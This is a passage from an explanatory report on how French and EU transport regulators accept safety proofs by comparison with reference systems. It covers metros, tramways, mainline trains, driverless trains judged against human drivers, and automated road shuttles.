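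The STRMTG explained this wording in its February 2022 guide. The guide is not binding, but an applicant who follows it can presume that the safety file complies. An applicant may also propose another form of proof, if an independent body evaluates it and the state's inspectors accept it. The guide covers accidents that arise from running the system, but not vandalism, suspicious packages or the working conditions of maintenance staff.

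### Offsetting one risk with another

Because the comparison is made "globally", a designer can offset a weakness in one part of the system with a gain from another piece of equipment or from an operating or maintenance rule. Suppose the old trams brake at 2.8 metres per second squared and stop from 30 km/h in about 12.4 metres, while the new ones brake at 2.5 and need 13.9 metres. If the operator limits the new trams to 28 km/h where pedestrians cross, they stop in about 12.1 metres. The speed limit then becomes part of the safety argument, and drivers have to obey it for as long as the trams run.

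The STRMTG sets two limits on offsetting. One is that applicants may not count the safety gained when people leave their cars for the new line. In an invented example, cars kill four people per billion kilometres travelled, existing tramways kill 0.5 and a badly designed new tramway kills one. If the new line replaces 100 million kilometres of car travel a year, it saves 0.3 lives a year even though it is twice as dangerous as existing tramways. If applicants could count that gain, almost any tramway safer than a car would pass, and the STRMTG warns that this would lower the safety of future systems.

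Applicants also may not offset a higher risk of collective accidents, such as derailments, collisions and fires, with a lower risk of individual ones, such as a train striking a pedestrian. Suppose new signalling raises the frequency of a collision that kills 50 people from once in 1,000 years to once in 500, which adds 0.05 expected deaths a year. Platform doors on the same line prevent one fatal fall every ten years, which saves 0.1 lives a year. Fewer people would die overall, but the STRMTG would not accept the trade. Its reasons are the severity of collective accidents and the public's aversion to them.

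This limit can lead to more deaths on average. The difference in reliability between the two estimates justifies it better than public aversion does. Operators can count falls from platforms, but nobody can observe whether a collision happens once every 500 years or once every 1,000, so the trade would mean accepting a guessed increase in collisions in return for a measured reduction in falls.

Offsetting is also a fallback. In its 2011 guide, the STRMTG had applicants prove equivalence separately for each type of accident, and allowed trade-offs between types only if that failed.

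### A benchmark that moves

"At least equivalent" means that safety must not fall below a level fixed in advance. Matching the older system may not be enough, because the applicant must list every difference between the standards that applied to that system and those in force now, and either close each gap or justify leaving it. A city that copies its 2008 trams therefore cannot ignore a stricter fire standard published since. For a new system or a substantial modification, the applicable standards are those in force when the applicant files its first full safety file, so a later revision does not automatically require a redesign.

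The reference system also needs favourable operating feedback over at least two years, a minimum that the 2011 guide did not contain. Feedback is favourable if no accident or near-accident has revealed a safety defect. This rule can exclude a system with visible problems, but two years is too short to establish that a system is safe against derailment. If a good line averages one derailment every 50 years, a line five times worse averages one every ten, and would still have about an 82% chance of going two years without one. Near-accidents are more frequent and give earlier warning, but only if operators report them.

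The level of safety must also last for the whole life of the system, so an ageing train has to remain as safe as it was before. The STRMTG (2025) gives the example of OrlyVal, the automatic metro serving Orly airport, which uses trains from 1991. To keep them running beyond 30 years, the applicant submitted a file on how it would show that safety had not declined. Siemens concluded that the maintenance methods still fitted the original safety demonstration, and an approved assessor evaluated the approach.

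### Three means of proof

Where binding technical regulations exist, the applicant must follow them unless they allow an exemption. For everything else the STRMTG accepts three means of proof, separately or in combination:

- **Recognised standards.** The applicant shows that the equipment conforms to a relevant standard or STRMTG guide. These documents are voluntary, but they set the minimum the STRMTG accepts without further justification. A designer who departs from one has to show that the alternative is equivalent.
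- **The difference-based approach.** Where no relevant standard exists, the applicant may compare the system or subsystem with one already in service.
- **Explicit risk analysis.** For an innovation with no reference, or if the applicant prefers it, the analysis goes accident by accident under EN 50126-1, the European railway standard for demonstrating safety, or another recognised method. It must show that the design meets a safety objective set beforehand.

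European Union railway law offers a similar choice. The French rules prefer standards and use comparison with a named system to fill the gaps, whereas the American 510(k) always requires the maker to name a predicate, and standards mostly help to show that the new device matches it.

The order also protects against gradual drift along a predicate chain. Each French tramway may take the previous one as its reference, but it must also meet current standards, which do not weaken because an earlier builder used a small allowance. The protection is weaker for features that no standard covers, and those are the features for which applicants need a reference system.

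### Choosing the reference and listing the differences

The state's inspectors must accept the reference system. Besides its two-year record, it has to meet several conditions:

- Its functions and operating conditions must be comparable with those of the new system. A metro needs a metro as its reference and a tramway needs a tramway, although functions common to both, such as doors, can cross over.
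- Its own safety objective must be relevant to the new project.
- It must run in France or, failing that, in the European Union or a country with equivalent rules. A foreign system is acceptable if an independent body, approved or accredited for the task, has assessed it against standards that the French state recognises. Otherwise the inspectors decide case by case.

The STRMTG prefers a reference that entered service recently. The three abandoned hips in the ASR XL's chain of predicates could not have served as references under these rules, because they were no longer in use and had poor records.

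An applicant may use different references for different subsystems, much as an American device maker may cite several predicates. The STRMTG prefers to keep the number small and asks applicants to pay particular attention to the points where the subsystems meet.

Trams in city streets are harder to compare. The safety of a crossing depends on local traffic, speeds and road users, and the STRMTG concedes that comparison with another system does not always make sense there. Experience with one clearly identified risk at one type of crossing may still count as evidence. Comparison is even harder for automated road vehicles, to which France has extended the principle.

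Once the inspectors accept the reference, the applicant compares the two systems' technology, conditions of use and maintenance. This requires complete knowledge of the older system, including its "exported requirements", the duties that its designers passed on to the operator. The 28 km/h limit on the trams with weaker brakes is an example. A city that copied those trams without the limit would have identical vehicles but a lower level of safety.

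The applicant must also justify that the list of differences is complete. For repeat vehicle orders, STRMTG's *Acquisition ou modifications des véhicules* (2022) calls for an independent reviewer to evaluate the applicant's method for finding the differences and its reasons for accepting them.

### Why the file must describe the whole system

An applicant who uses the difference-based approach must submit a file that describes the new system in full and includes the safety evidence for the reference, not just a list of differences. With only the list, a reader could check each difference but would be unlikely to notice a missing one.

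The other reason is that interfaces differ from one city to the next. In 2011 the STRMTG said this was why the state authorises each guided transport system individually, whereas a road vehicle receives national approval by type.

In *REX partagé sur l'instruction des dossiers de sécurité*, three STRMTG officials, de Labonnefon, Santarromana and Dusserre (2025), list faults that are still common in the safety files they receive. Some files are too generic, or cite annexes that applicants never send. Files for new vehicles often cover the contact between vehicle and track but not the rest of the network, such as its bridges, station equipment and traffic lights.

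Adding up probabilities would not solve the problem of a missing interface, which helps explain the STRMTG's objection to a purely numerical proof for a whole system. An engineer can estimate how often a door control fails from the failure rates of its parts, but can't use those rates to estimate the chance that a passenger in a crowd steps into the gap beside a curved platform.

Accident statistics are of limited help because deaths are rare. *Journées d'échanges tramways et métro 2025* (Le Roy and Fasquel, 2025), the minutes of a meeting between the STRMTG and the industry, gives a provisional count of four deaths in 2024 on French metros and the RER, the Paris regional express network, for more than 2.5 billion passengers. At that rate, a line with 100 million passengers a year would have one death about every six years, and a line twice as dangerous would have one about every three years.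 It would take decades of service to tell the two apart with confidence.

### Driverless trains on line 4 of the Paris metro

The Paris operator RATP converted line 1 to fully driverless running in 2012 and line 4 in 2023. Such projects require two main safety files. Before work starts, the applicant submits a preliminary safety file with the risk analysis, the planned measures and the test programme. The prefect, who represents the state locally, must approve it. Before the line opens, the applicant submits a second file to show that the builders kept every commitment and that later changes did not undermine the safety objective. If the prefect does not answer within three months of receiving a complete file, this legally counts as a refusal.

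An approved assessor reports on both files, covering infrastructure, signalling and control, energy, rolling stock and, for tramways, street layout. The applicant chooses the assessor, who must be independent of the project's owner, designer, builder and operator and must not have worked on the system in the previous five years. These rules guard against the obvious conflicts of interest, but STRMTG's *Activity Report 2025* describes the approved bodies as few and generally small, so an assessor is likely to meet the same applicants again on later projects.

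Much of line 4 stayed as it was, including its tunnels and curved stations. The old line also provided one of the benchmarks in Article 3, the existing level of safety. Le Roy and Fasquel report that Omari, an RATP engineer, said line 4 had run very well before the conversion, with a driver who watched passengers get on and off. Without the driver, the gap between train and platform in the curved stations carried a higher risk, so it had to be examined again although nobody had moved the platforms.

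To address the gap between trains and platforms, the RATP used every kind of evidence that the STRMTG accepts. A French order of 2009 on accessibility limits gaps to 5 cm, and the STRMTG regards the risk as covered in stations that comply. No standard covers the wider gaps on older lines, so the RATP set its own thresholds from operating feedback and body measurements. It takes some measure when the gap reaches 11 cm, roughly the size of a child's foot, and no longer considers passive equipment sufficient at 15 cm. For the space between the train and the platform doors, the test is whether a rugby ball could get stuck there, because a person could then get stuck too.

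Where the gap is too large, cameras compare the space with a reference image, and the train cannot leave if they detect someone. If two cameras fail, the system treats the gap as occupied. This is a new function, and the RATP gave it its own reliability target, safety integrity level 3, the second-highest of four. For equipment in continuous use, that level means less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. The supplier of the platform door control for line 1 worked to the same level to prevent the doors from opening at the wrong time, according to CLEARSY's *Dispositif d'ouverture et de fermeture des façades de quai ligne 1* (2021). That control was independent of the system that ran the trains.

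Line 1 had been driverless for 11 years by 2023 and would meet the current conditions for a reference system, but it could not settle every question on line 4. In a presentation published by ENSTA, a French engineering school, Siemens Mobility listed what it had to deal with there: several types of train, an existing control centre, tall platform doors and an extension to Bagneux. Siemens also had to make considerable changes to the system's architecture to meet cybersecurity rules introduced after the project had started. Freezing the standards at the start of a project protects it from revisions to voluntary standards, but evidently not from every change in the law.

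Omari reported that nobody had fallen into the gap or become trapped between the two sets of doors since the platform doors were installed. This is encouraging, but it is the operator's own count over a few years. The thresholds have not been independently confirmed, and in 2025 the STRMTG started a two-year study to determine the risk associated with each gap size. The RATP found that it could not apply the metro thresholds to line B of the RER, because the gaps there are larger and the platforms would have needed so many warning devices that passengers could not have made sense of them.

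### Ordering the same tram again

A repeat order saves more work than a conversion. Suppose a city that already runs 20 trams orders 10 more of the same model. Under the STRMTG's 2022 guide on vehicles, the city submits an "intent file" that lists all technical differences from the authorised model, and the differences between the standards used for that model and those a new design would have to meet. An independent reviewer examines the list. If no difference is substantial, the city does not need the two full safety files. Instead, someone independent of the manufacturer, such as an approved assessor, certifies that each new tram conforms to the authorised model.

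The city reuses the original safety demonstration but checks the standards and each vehicle's conformity again. This saves considerable time, because reviewing each full file can take up to four months and the applicant needs at least five months after signing the contract to prepare the design file.

Since an April 2025 decree, the prefect has had to authorise every vehicle, including those in repeat orders. At the 2025 meeting, Lesot, of the Paris region's transport authority, said the authority had not expected the change and that it would have consequences. De Labonnefon answered that the STRMTG saw it as a clarification, and that its earlier flexibility had caused difficulties, especially when vehicles departed from the regulations. The STRMTG intends to keep the analysis of differences, so a repeat order should still need less new evidence than a new design, though not necessarily fewer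 approvals.

### Changing the software after opening

A driverless metro does not stay the same for long after it opens, because engineers correct faults and improve the software. The modified version still has to meet the GAME principle. STRMTG's *Attendus des services de l'Etat sur les modifications d'automatisme de conduite* (2025) sets out what the state expects for each kind of change:

| Change to the automation | What the state expects |
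|---|---|
| No effect on safety, in equipment without a safety role | An entry in the annual report, or a notice |
| No effect on safety, but in safety equipment | A notice and an independent review |
| An effect on safety | An intent file with the independent reviewer's opinion, which takes two months to examine |
| A substantial modification | The full procedure with two safety files, which usually takes five months to examine |

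A modification is substantial if it alters the demonstration in the existing safety file. Where there is no such file, a modification is substantial if it notably affects the safety functions or needs new technology.

Operators at the 2025 meeting questioned the boundary between the last two rows. Omari argued that any change that affects safety must be substantial, and that a change that does not should not need an intent file. Dusserre, of the STRMTG, answered that engineers can alter a safety function while their process keeps the original level of safety, and that they show this in the intent file. He admitted that all the categories except substantial modification are fairly subjective. An operator that wants to avoid the longer procedure therefore has some room to classify a change favourably, although an independent reviewer and the STRMTG can disagree.

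The other complaint was about how long reviews take. Dadou, of Lyon's transport authority, expected new software versions to arrive faster than the state could examine them. Dusserre pointed to Lille, where the new system had opened the previous December and already needed changes. The builder, operator and authorities there discussed each change early to shorten the formal review. Santarromana, also of the STRMTG, suggested that applicants describe in the original safety file how they will manage later software changes. That would bring French practice closer to the FDA's predetermined change control plans, but the prefect would approve a process for making changes without a list of the changes.

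## Reference systems in the European Union's railway rules

The GAME decree governs French metros and tramways, but mainline trains throughout the European Union come under the common method in Regulation 402/2013, which the European Commission amended in 2015. The method covers changes to equipment, to operating rules and to how a railway company is organised. Whoever makes the change, usually a train operator, a track owner or a manufacturer, is the "proposer" and has to assess the risk. An independent assessment body checks that work only if the proposer has judged the change significant.

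### When a change counts as significant

A change with no effect on safety needs no assessment under the method. For any other change, the proposer applies six criteria by expert judgement. Suppose a train company wants to replace the software that controls the doors on 60 regional trains:

| Criterion | The door software |
|---|---|
| Consequence of failure, in the worst credible case | A door opens at speed and a passenger falls out |
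| Novelty, for the industry or for the company | Other operators use the software, but this company never has |
| Complexity | The software exchanges signals with the brakes |
| Difficulty of monitoring | Low, because the trains record every door fault |
| Difficulty of reversing the change | Low, because technicians can reload the old version |
| Earlier changes that the company judged not significant | Last year the company lengthened the trains and shortened the door warning |

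The regulation sets no weights or thresholds for the criteria. The British regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, suggests one way to combine them in its guidance, *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* (2024). The proposer uses novelty and complexity to judge how uncertain the outcome is, considers that uncertainty together with the worst consequence, and uses monitoring and reversibility to decide doubtful cases. Because engineers can seldom restore an old system, the regulator interprets reversibility more broadly, as the ability to step in before a hazard causes harm. The door software would probably count as significant because the company has no experience with it and a failure could kill someone.

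The criterion of earlier changes, which the regulation calls "additionality", protects against small changes adding up to a significant one. Each of the three changes in the example looked minor, but together they leave the last door unwatched if the new software relies on the guard to notice a trapped bag. The guard can no longer see that door on the longer trains, and passengers have less time to get clear of it. The British regulator tells proposers to judge a change together with all other safety-related changes since the last full assessment, or since 23 May 2013 if that is later. Proposers may not split a significant change into small ones. The FDA's rule that a maker compares its device with the last cleared version has the same purpose. It also has the same limit, because the count of changes starts again after each full assessment.

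*10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers from the Safety and Reliability Society, explains that a company must control the risks of a change whether or not the change is significant. Only a significant change needs an independent assessor. The assessor may not question the company's decision about significance, so the company that would pay for the assessment decides whether to have one.

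Many companies appear to have used this freedom badly. Jovicic (2018) reviewed the method for the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA) in *Report on the return of Experience (REX)* and found that companies judged only 2 to 5% of changes significant. Jovicic called the concept "completely misused". Companies wanted to avoid the formal process and the cost of an assessor, and some feared that an outsider would see their internal problems. Their written justifications were usually poor or missing, and people in the same company could reach different decisions about the same change.

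Most changes on a railway are probably minor, so the low percentage does not prove misuse. The missing justifications are better evidence of it. Only 38 of the 115 organisations that ERA consulted replied, and 21 of them were assessment bodies, which get more work when companies declare more changes significant. However, national authorities and assessors who saw the draft accepted its general picture, and some thought it too favourable to large companies.

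ERA nevertheless concluded that the method was effective, because the companies that applied it properly had good results. ERA estimated that these were no more than 10 to 15% of operators, track owners and maintenance firms. Their experience shows that the method can work when capable companies use it, but gives little evidence of whether additionality stops drift in the rest of the industry.

### Three ways to accept a risk

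After finding a change significant, the proposer describes the system and lists every reasonably foreseeable hazard in a hazard record. It can set aside risks too small to be worth reducing. The British regulator gives a meteorite strike and a paper cut as examples. For every other hazard, the proposer shows that the risk is acceptable with a code of practice, a similar reference system or an explicit risk estimation. It may use different ones of these three principles for different hazards, and the assessment body may not impose a particular one.

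A code of practice, such as a European standard, must be widely recognised in the railway industry, relevant to the hazard and available to assessors. A proposer may use a standard from another field, such as aviation, if it can justify the choice to the assessment body. If the design departs from the code, the proposer must show that the alternative is at least as safe. Jovicic found that companies preferred codes of practice but often forgot to check whether the code suited the hazard.

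Explicit risk estimation may be qualitative or numerical. Companies rarely used this principle because it takes the most expertise and money, but it remained the preferred one for signalling and innovative technology.

For numerical estimates, the regulation sets design targets of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ failures per operating hour for electronic and programmable equipment, depending on how many people an accident could kill. These targets apply where a failure could lead "directly" to the accident, meaning that nothing else has to fail first. If something else must also fail, the designer can use a less demanding target. For example, a brake controller fault might lead to a collision only when an independent emergency system also fails, which happens once in 100 times. A controller failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour then gives a collision rate of 10⁻⁷ × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour.

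Besides meeting the target failure rate, the designer must follow a development process strict enough for that target, because the calculated rate covers random breakdowns but not systematic faults in the software.

Equivalence affects even these fixed numbers. A country may notify a national rule demanding a stricter target if it needs one to maintain its existing level of safety. A proposer may use a looser target for a particular hazard after showing that this target maintains the existing level of safety in the country concerned.

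### What a reference system must satisfy

A reference system must have proved acceptably safe in use, and its functions, interfaces and conditions of use must be similar to those of the new system. It must also still qualify for approval in the country where the change will take place.

Suppose a track owner uses radar at 200 level crossings to detect cars stuck on the rails, and wants to install the same radar at another crossing. The radar has a good record and still meets current rules. The function and climate are the same, but trains pass the new crossing at 160 km/h instead of 120 km/h. At the existing crossings, the barriers start to close when a train is 1,000 metres away, which gives 30 seconds of warning. At 160 km/h, the same distance gives 22.5 seconds.

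The track owner can take the reference system's safety requirements from its safety analysis or service record and enter them in the new crossing's hazard record. Hazards that the older system covers count as acceptable. For the higher speed, the owner must show at least the same level of safety through a code of practice, a second reference system or an explicit estimation. If it cannot, it has to add safety measures. The owner could move the point that triggers the barriers to about 1,330 metres from the crossing, which restores the 30 seconds.

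The main difference from the American 510(k) is that the older system must still qualify for approval in the country where the change is made. A system that would pass in Poland therefore cannot serve as a reference in Germany if the German authority would reject it.

Jovicic found that companies often forgot to check this condition. Without the check, a European comparison could use an outdated system as its reference, as an American one can, and a later project could then use the newly approved system as its own reference.

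Jovicic also found weaknesses in the rest of the assessment that would undermine any comparison. Descriptions of the new system were usually incomplete, particularly about its interfaces. Companies often wrote the risk assessment at the end of a project to satisfy the law, and appointed the assessor after they had frozen the design. An assessor who found an overlooked deviation at that stage could rarely get the design changed.

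### Why a good service record proves less than it seems to

A reference system has to be "proven in use", but for equipment that must almost never fail, a good record is weak evidence. The British regulator says a proposer needs to know how many of the devices are in service, how many hours a day they run, and how many unsafe failures they have had.

Suppose 500 signalling devices have each run for 16 hours a day over five years without an unsafe failure, for a total of 14.6 million hours. We can conclude from this record, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the number of hours, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. That limit is above the looser design target and about 200 times the stricter one, so the record does not establish that the devices meet either.

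The regulation does not require a separate estimate for a risk that a reference system already covers. This rule alone would allow approval of a device on a service record much too weak to show that it meets the design target. To prevent this, the British regulator also requires the new device to meet the same safety requirements as the old one, including those for backup components, engineering principles and the quality of the development process. Most of the confidence therefore comes from how engineers designed the older device, and the service record is mainly used to check that it fails no more often than they predicted.

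The record may also come from different conditions. In the crossing example, 200 radars with no missed cars don't show how safe the radar would be at a crossing where trains arrive eight seconds sooner. The proposer can correct for a difference in speed because it is easy to see. Differences in drainage, vegetation or the habits of local drivers are harder to spot and may matter as much.

Unreported incidents are a further problem. If a door opens on the wrong side in an empty siding, nobody is hurt, and the crew may close it without reporting the failure. The failure is still unsafe, and a record that omits it makes the door look safer than it is. Accidents with casualties are much harder to overlook but, as on the French metros, they are too rare to give a reliable rate.

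European institutions are trying to improve safety reporting. The European Commission's draft *Commission Delegated Regulation* (November 2025) includes common rules for operators to report occurrences. ERA's *Common Safety Methods on Assessment of Safety Level & Safety Performance* describes an Information Sharing System that would let railway companies use one another's safety data. According to ALLRAIL's *Joint Letter on the adoption of the Common Safety Method*, industry associations support the aim but want Europe to build on existing national reporting systems. Shared data would help most with rare failures, since no single operator sees enough of them.

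### One approval for many trains and many countries

Railway law also saves work by accepting an assessment that someone else has already completed. In the simplest case, type authorisation, an authority approves one vehicle type, and the manufacturer then declares that each new vehicle conforms to it. This is an equivalence argument with, ideally, no differences to examine. Conformity decisions take about three working days on average, according to *Simplification of the European Vehicle Authorisation Process* (2026), a paper from CER, the association of European railway companies.

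Since June 2019, ERA has issued vehicle authorisations valid in several countries, as described in ERA's *4th railway package implementation*. Each covers a defined "area of use", the networks on which the vehicle may run. Extending that area requires another authorisation.

Under mutual recognition, an assessment body must accept another body's report on a system that has already passed the common method. The system must be used under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions as those already assessed, and the earlier assessment must have applied equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. This is stricter than the rule for reference systems, which need only similar conditions, but it saves more work because nobody has to analyse deviations. The design targets support mutual recognition because a country normally cannot demand stricter ones before it recognises another country's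 assessment.

Countries have also removed many of the national rules that made vehicles pass separate checks at each border. There were about 14,000 such rules for vehicle authorisation in January 2016, and after the clean-up 19 countries had about 900 in total, according to System Bahn.

The savings have still been smaller than planned. EU Reporter's *EU railways* (2025) describes a Commission evaluation that found the authorisation processes complex and at times burdensome. CER cites a survey in which authorising a trainset after an upgrade to the common European signalling system took one to four years, during which the train earned no revenue. ERA's part takes about five months, so most of the delay probably comes from preparing files for the various assessors.

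Because the system authorises vehicle types, a company must apply again whenever it makes the same change to another type. In France, one radio modification affected thousands of vehicles of 132 types. Assessors grouped the types into 12 configurations and assessed each configuration once. The companies still had to file 132 applications, because ERA's online portal could not handle several types at once. CER expects a planned automatic coupler for freight wagons to need several hundred applications for the same change.

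Some vehicles have lost access they used to have. Under older international agreements, freight wagons and passenger coaches could run across much of Europe. If a company now modifies such a wagon enough to need a new authorisation, the wagon may run only in countries where the company can document that it ran before. CER sees no safety reason for this. The rule bases the area of use on actual service, but a country the wagon never visited may have tracks just like those of its neighbours.

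Train makers have similar complaints. Their association, UNIFE (2026), says that projects in several countries slow down when national authorities request documents late. It proposes a "universal assessment", so that nobody has to evaluate an approved solution again for each vehicle type. ERA has proposed something similar, a standard package for retrofits.

These organisations represent companies that would save money, and there is some reason for caution. Jovicic reported that some large companies narrowed what the assessor could examine, did not want the report to make the limits clear, and then sought recognition for a much broader scope. A foreign authority that trusted such a report would be accepting something nobody had assessed. CER also proposes that qualified organisations certify some of their own changes under periodic audits, as in aviation. The misuse of the significance test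 is a strong argument for trying self-certification first on simple changes.

Recognition of safety assessments depends on law as well as engineering. Since Brexit, the EU has not accepted reports from British assessment bodies, although Britain kept nearly the same method.

### The train driver as a reference system

Driverless metros usually run on tracks with barriers that keep people and objects away. On an open railway, a driverless train has to use cameras and other sensors to detect a fallen tree or a person on the line, and the software that interprets the images normally uses machine learning. European rules require the common safety method for this equipment, so its maker has to choose one of the three principles.

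Codes of practice were little help at first. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control*, a 2022 report by Haxthausen, Lecomte and Peleska, noted that the main European railway standards gave no guidance on checking functions based on machine learning. An explicit risk estimation would have to cover how often every kind of obstacle appears and how often the software misses it. The remaining option is to compare the software with a reference system, in this case the human driver, who has always watched for obstacles.

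Tagiew and Balaji, who work at a research centre of the German Federal Railway Authority, argue in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) that the regulation allows a human driver to serve as the reference system for driverless software. The regulation requires only similar functions and interfaces, and a colour camera counts as similar to the human eye. The software need not copy everything a driver does. Engineers can divide the driver's work into functions, such as detecting an object and deciding whether it is an obstacle, and compare the software with the driver on each. Radar and laser sensors have no human counterpart, so the maker would have to treat them as deviations and show at least the same level of safety.

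To make the comparison, someone has to know how well drivers perform. Earlier measurements differ widely:

| Object | Distance at detection | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Person by day | 240 m | German field experiments |
| Person by day in a safety jacket | 400 m | German field experiments |
| Person at night, with or without the jacket | Under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Adult-sized target in clear conditions | 323 m (147 to 600 m) | Russian field experiments |
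| Child-sized target in clear conditions | 186 m (106 to 320 m) | Russian field experiments |
| Fallen rock | 30 m (7 to 100 m) | Japanese accident statistics |

The Russian figures are averages and the others are medians. Rocks are smaller than people, but how the data were collected probably also explains part of the gap. Accident statistics tend to leave out the rocks that drivers saw in time, whereas people in an experiment expect to see something.

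The new data come from two train simulators, one at the German Aerospace Center with 25 drivers and one at the Technical University of Berlin with 18. The drivers were all qualified and averaged roughly seven to ten years of experience. Cubes 90 or 180 centimetres wide appeared on or beside the track about 800 metres ahead, either in the bright orange of a German railway safety jacket or in a duller brown. The simulated train ran at 40, 100 or 160 km/h with different train protection systems. Drivers sounded the horn as soon as they saw a cube, and the researchers recorded the reaction time and the distance and time left before the train would reach it.

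This produced 711 measurements, 424 from the Aerospace Center and 287 from Berlin. Tagiew and Balaji published them as an open dataset and did not propose a pass mark. At 160 km/h, a train covers 800 metres in 18 seconds, or about 44 metres for each second the driver takes to react.

Even an alert driver often cannot prevent a collision. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 480 metres to stop. If the driver sees a person 240 metres ahead and brakes at once, the train is still moving at about 70 km/h when it reaches them. Tagiew and Balaji cite a study of accident data from January 2022 to January 2024 in an undisclosed European region. It found that drivers could avoid about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%) and about 12% across all conditions.

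The driver is therefore a modest standard for obstacle detection. Fences, signals and level crossings provide much of the railway's safety, and software that matched the driver would preserve the present level of safety but still fail to prevent most collisions with obstacles.

The dataset has several limits as a basis for approval:

- It does not report how many cubes the drivers missed. An obstacle that nobody notices is the most dangerous case, and a reaction time cannot represent it.
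- The measurements cover 35 combinations of conditions, with only 15 to 25 in each. If a driver reacts dangerously late once in 20 times, there is a 36% chance that 20 measurements include no such lapse.
- The drivers knew that cubes would appear, sometimes eight in half an hour, and that they would not hit them. In service a driver may go for months without meeting an obstacle.
- The track was straight and nearly level, so the results say little about curves.
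- The same cube looked almost twice as large in one simulator as in the other when it first appeared, which makes it hard to pool the results.

The drivers' alertness probably makes the reference stricter than ordinary driving would, which errs on the safe side. The lack of a count of overlooked cubes is more serious, because a maker could match the drivers' reaction times with software that sometimes fails to detect an obstacle. Tagiew and Balaji say that researchers should derive this count from the raw data or run further experiments.

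Real safety records would be more realistic than simulators, but Tagiew and Balaji note that railway operators seldom publish them willingly. Records from abroad may not meet the condition of similar operation and environment. Comparing one function at a time can miss things that a driver does without being asked. Haxthausen and colleagues point out that a driver may hear a rail break, which a camera cannot. The feature-by-feature comparison used for the ASR hip had a similar weakness.

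Tagiew and Balaji hope that the measurements will help turn a preliminary German specification, DIN SPEC 91516, into a full standard with performance targets based on human drivers. A maker could then test its software against published figures instead of measuring drivers itself. The comparison with a reference system would in effect become a code of practice. Any error in measuring the drivers would carry over to every train that met the standard.

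## The GAME principle applied to automated road vehicles in France

French law applies the GAME principle to driverless road services as well as to metros and tramways. The rules date from a decree of 29 June 2021, according to the Ministère de l'Écologie's *Cadre règlementaire national relatif aux conditions d'utilisation des véhicules automatisés* (2022). They cover automated road transport systems (ARTS), which consist of driverless vehicles, supporting technical installations, a predefined route or zone, and rules for operation and maintenance. Software drives the vehicles, but under the rules in STRMTG's *The French regulatory framework*, a remote operator may switch the system on or off, tell it to perform a manoeuvre, or confirm one it proposes.

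The GAME principle is harder to apply on a road than on a metro line. A new metro has many predecessors with long records, and it runs on its own track. A driverless shuttle shares the street with cyclists, delivery vans and children, and very few similar shuttles have any record, so many applicants have no reference system.

### What the transport code requires

Article R. 3152-2 of the transport code contains the GAME rule for automated road vehicles, and STRMTG's *Principe « GAME »* (2025) is the official guide to applying it. The article repeats the standard in the decree for metros and tramways, but adds that the comparison must consider the traffic conditions that the applicant can reasonably foresee on the route, as well as good practice and operating feedback. If no comparable system exists, the applicant may establish the level of safety through a specific safety study.

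The vehicles first need ordinary road approval, but this covers only the vehicle. A shuttle can pass every brake and light test and still stop where passengers have to step out into traffic. The applicant therefore also has to prove that the whole service is safe, analyse its route and deal with cyberattacks. The applicant may also draw up a systematic set of traffic scenarios, which lowers the risk of overlooking a critical one.

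The November 2025 edition of the guide extends the same method to driverless freight, although an ARTS may not carry dangerous goods. As on the railways, applicants may offset a weakness in one place with a gain elsewhere, but they may not count the lives saved when people switch from cars to the new service.

### The order of the three approaches

The applicant addresses each hazard separately, with the same choices as the builder of a metro. It uses regulations or recognised standards where they exist, and may use the difference-based approach or an explicit risk analysis only where neither exists.

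For an ARTS project, the applicable standards are those in force when the approved assessor gives a favourable opinion on the preliminary safety file, rather than when the applicant files, as for a metro. An ARTS project is therefore exposed to new standards for longer, which matters because engineers are still writing many of the standards in this field.

Few standards exist for ARTS themselves, so the STRMTG lets applicants borrow them from other kinds of transport within the explicit risk analysis. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025), a longer companion to the application guide, gives examples:

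| Hazard | Possible source of requirements | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| A standing passenger falls when the shuttle brakes | Tramway braking standard | Yes |
| A passenger slips on the floor | UN regulation for buses | Yes |
| A door opens while the shuttle is moving | Bus regulation plus a failure analysis, or the railway door standard | No |
| Fire breaks out with no staff on board | Driverless metro standard, adapted, plus railway fire standards | No |

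If one borrowed standard covers the hazard completely, the applicant only has to show that the standard suits an ARTS and comply with it. Otherwise, the applicant has to analyse the hazard explicitly.

Borrowed standards can also conflict. A limit on braking protects standing passengers, but it may prevent the shuttle from stopping in time for a pedestrian. A shuttle travelling at 30 km/h needs about 11.6 metres to stop if it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, and about 5.8 metres if it brakes at 6. If a child steps out eight metres ahead, only the harder braking avoids a collision. The applicant has to find such conflicts, because each standard can be sound by itself.

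### What can serve as a reference system

The conditions for a reference system are largely those for a metro, including at least two years in service with positive operating feedback, and functions and operating conditions comparable with those of the new system. The guide for ARTS specifies three further points:

- The reference must be another ARTS. An ordinary bus or a driverless metro does not qualify, although the applicant may compare a shared component, such as a door, if the approved assessor agrees.
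- A service that has since closed can qualify if it ran for two years.
- A French reference must have passed the official evaluation for ARTS. If a foreign one does not meet the usual conditions, the approved assessor decides case by case.

The comparison then follows the metro procedure, but a different body accepts the reference. For a metro, the state's inspectors accept it, while for an ARTS the approved assessor evaluates the choice and sends its opinion to the STRMTG. A small group of assessors therefore has considerable influence over the first comparisons, when there are no precedents.

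As with metro derailments, two years of service provides little evidence about serious accidents on the road. Suppose a pair of shuttles drives 160,000 km in two years. At the rate the STRMTG gives for urban public transport, about 5.8 accidents with non-fatal injuries per 10 million km, an ordinary bus service would have 0.09 such accidents. A service five times as dangerous would have about 0.46, and a 63% chance of having none. Two years of service can show that a shuttle often brakes for no reason or misses its stops, but meeting the condition is weak evidence that the shuttle rarely injures anyone.

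Operators must report on safety every year under Article R. 3152-14, following STRMTG's *Rapport annuel sur la sécurité de l'exploitation des STRA* (2026). STRMTG's *Traitement des événements intéressant la sécurité des STRA* (2026) gives separate guidance on individual events. If operators report near-misses honestly, a later applicant will have more than a short list of accidents to use for comparison.

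### Why one route cannot stand in for another

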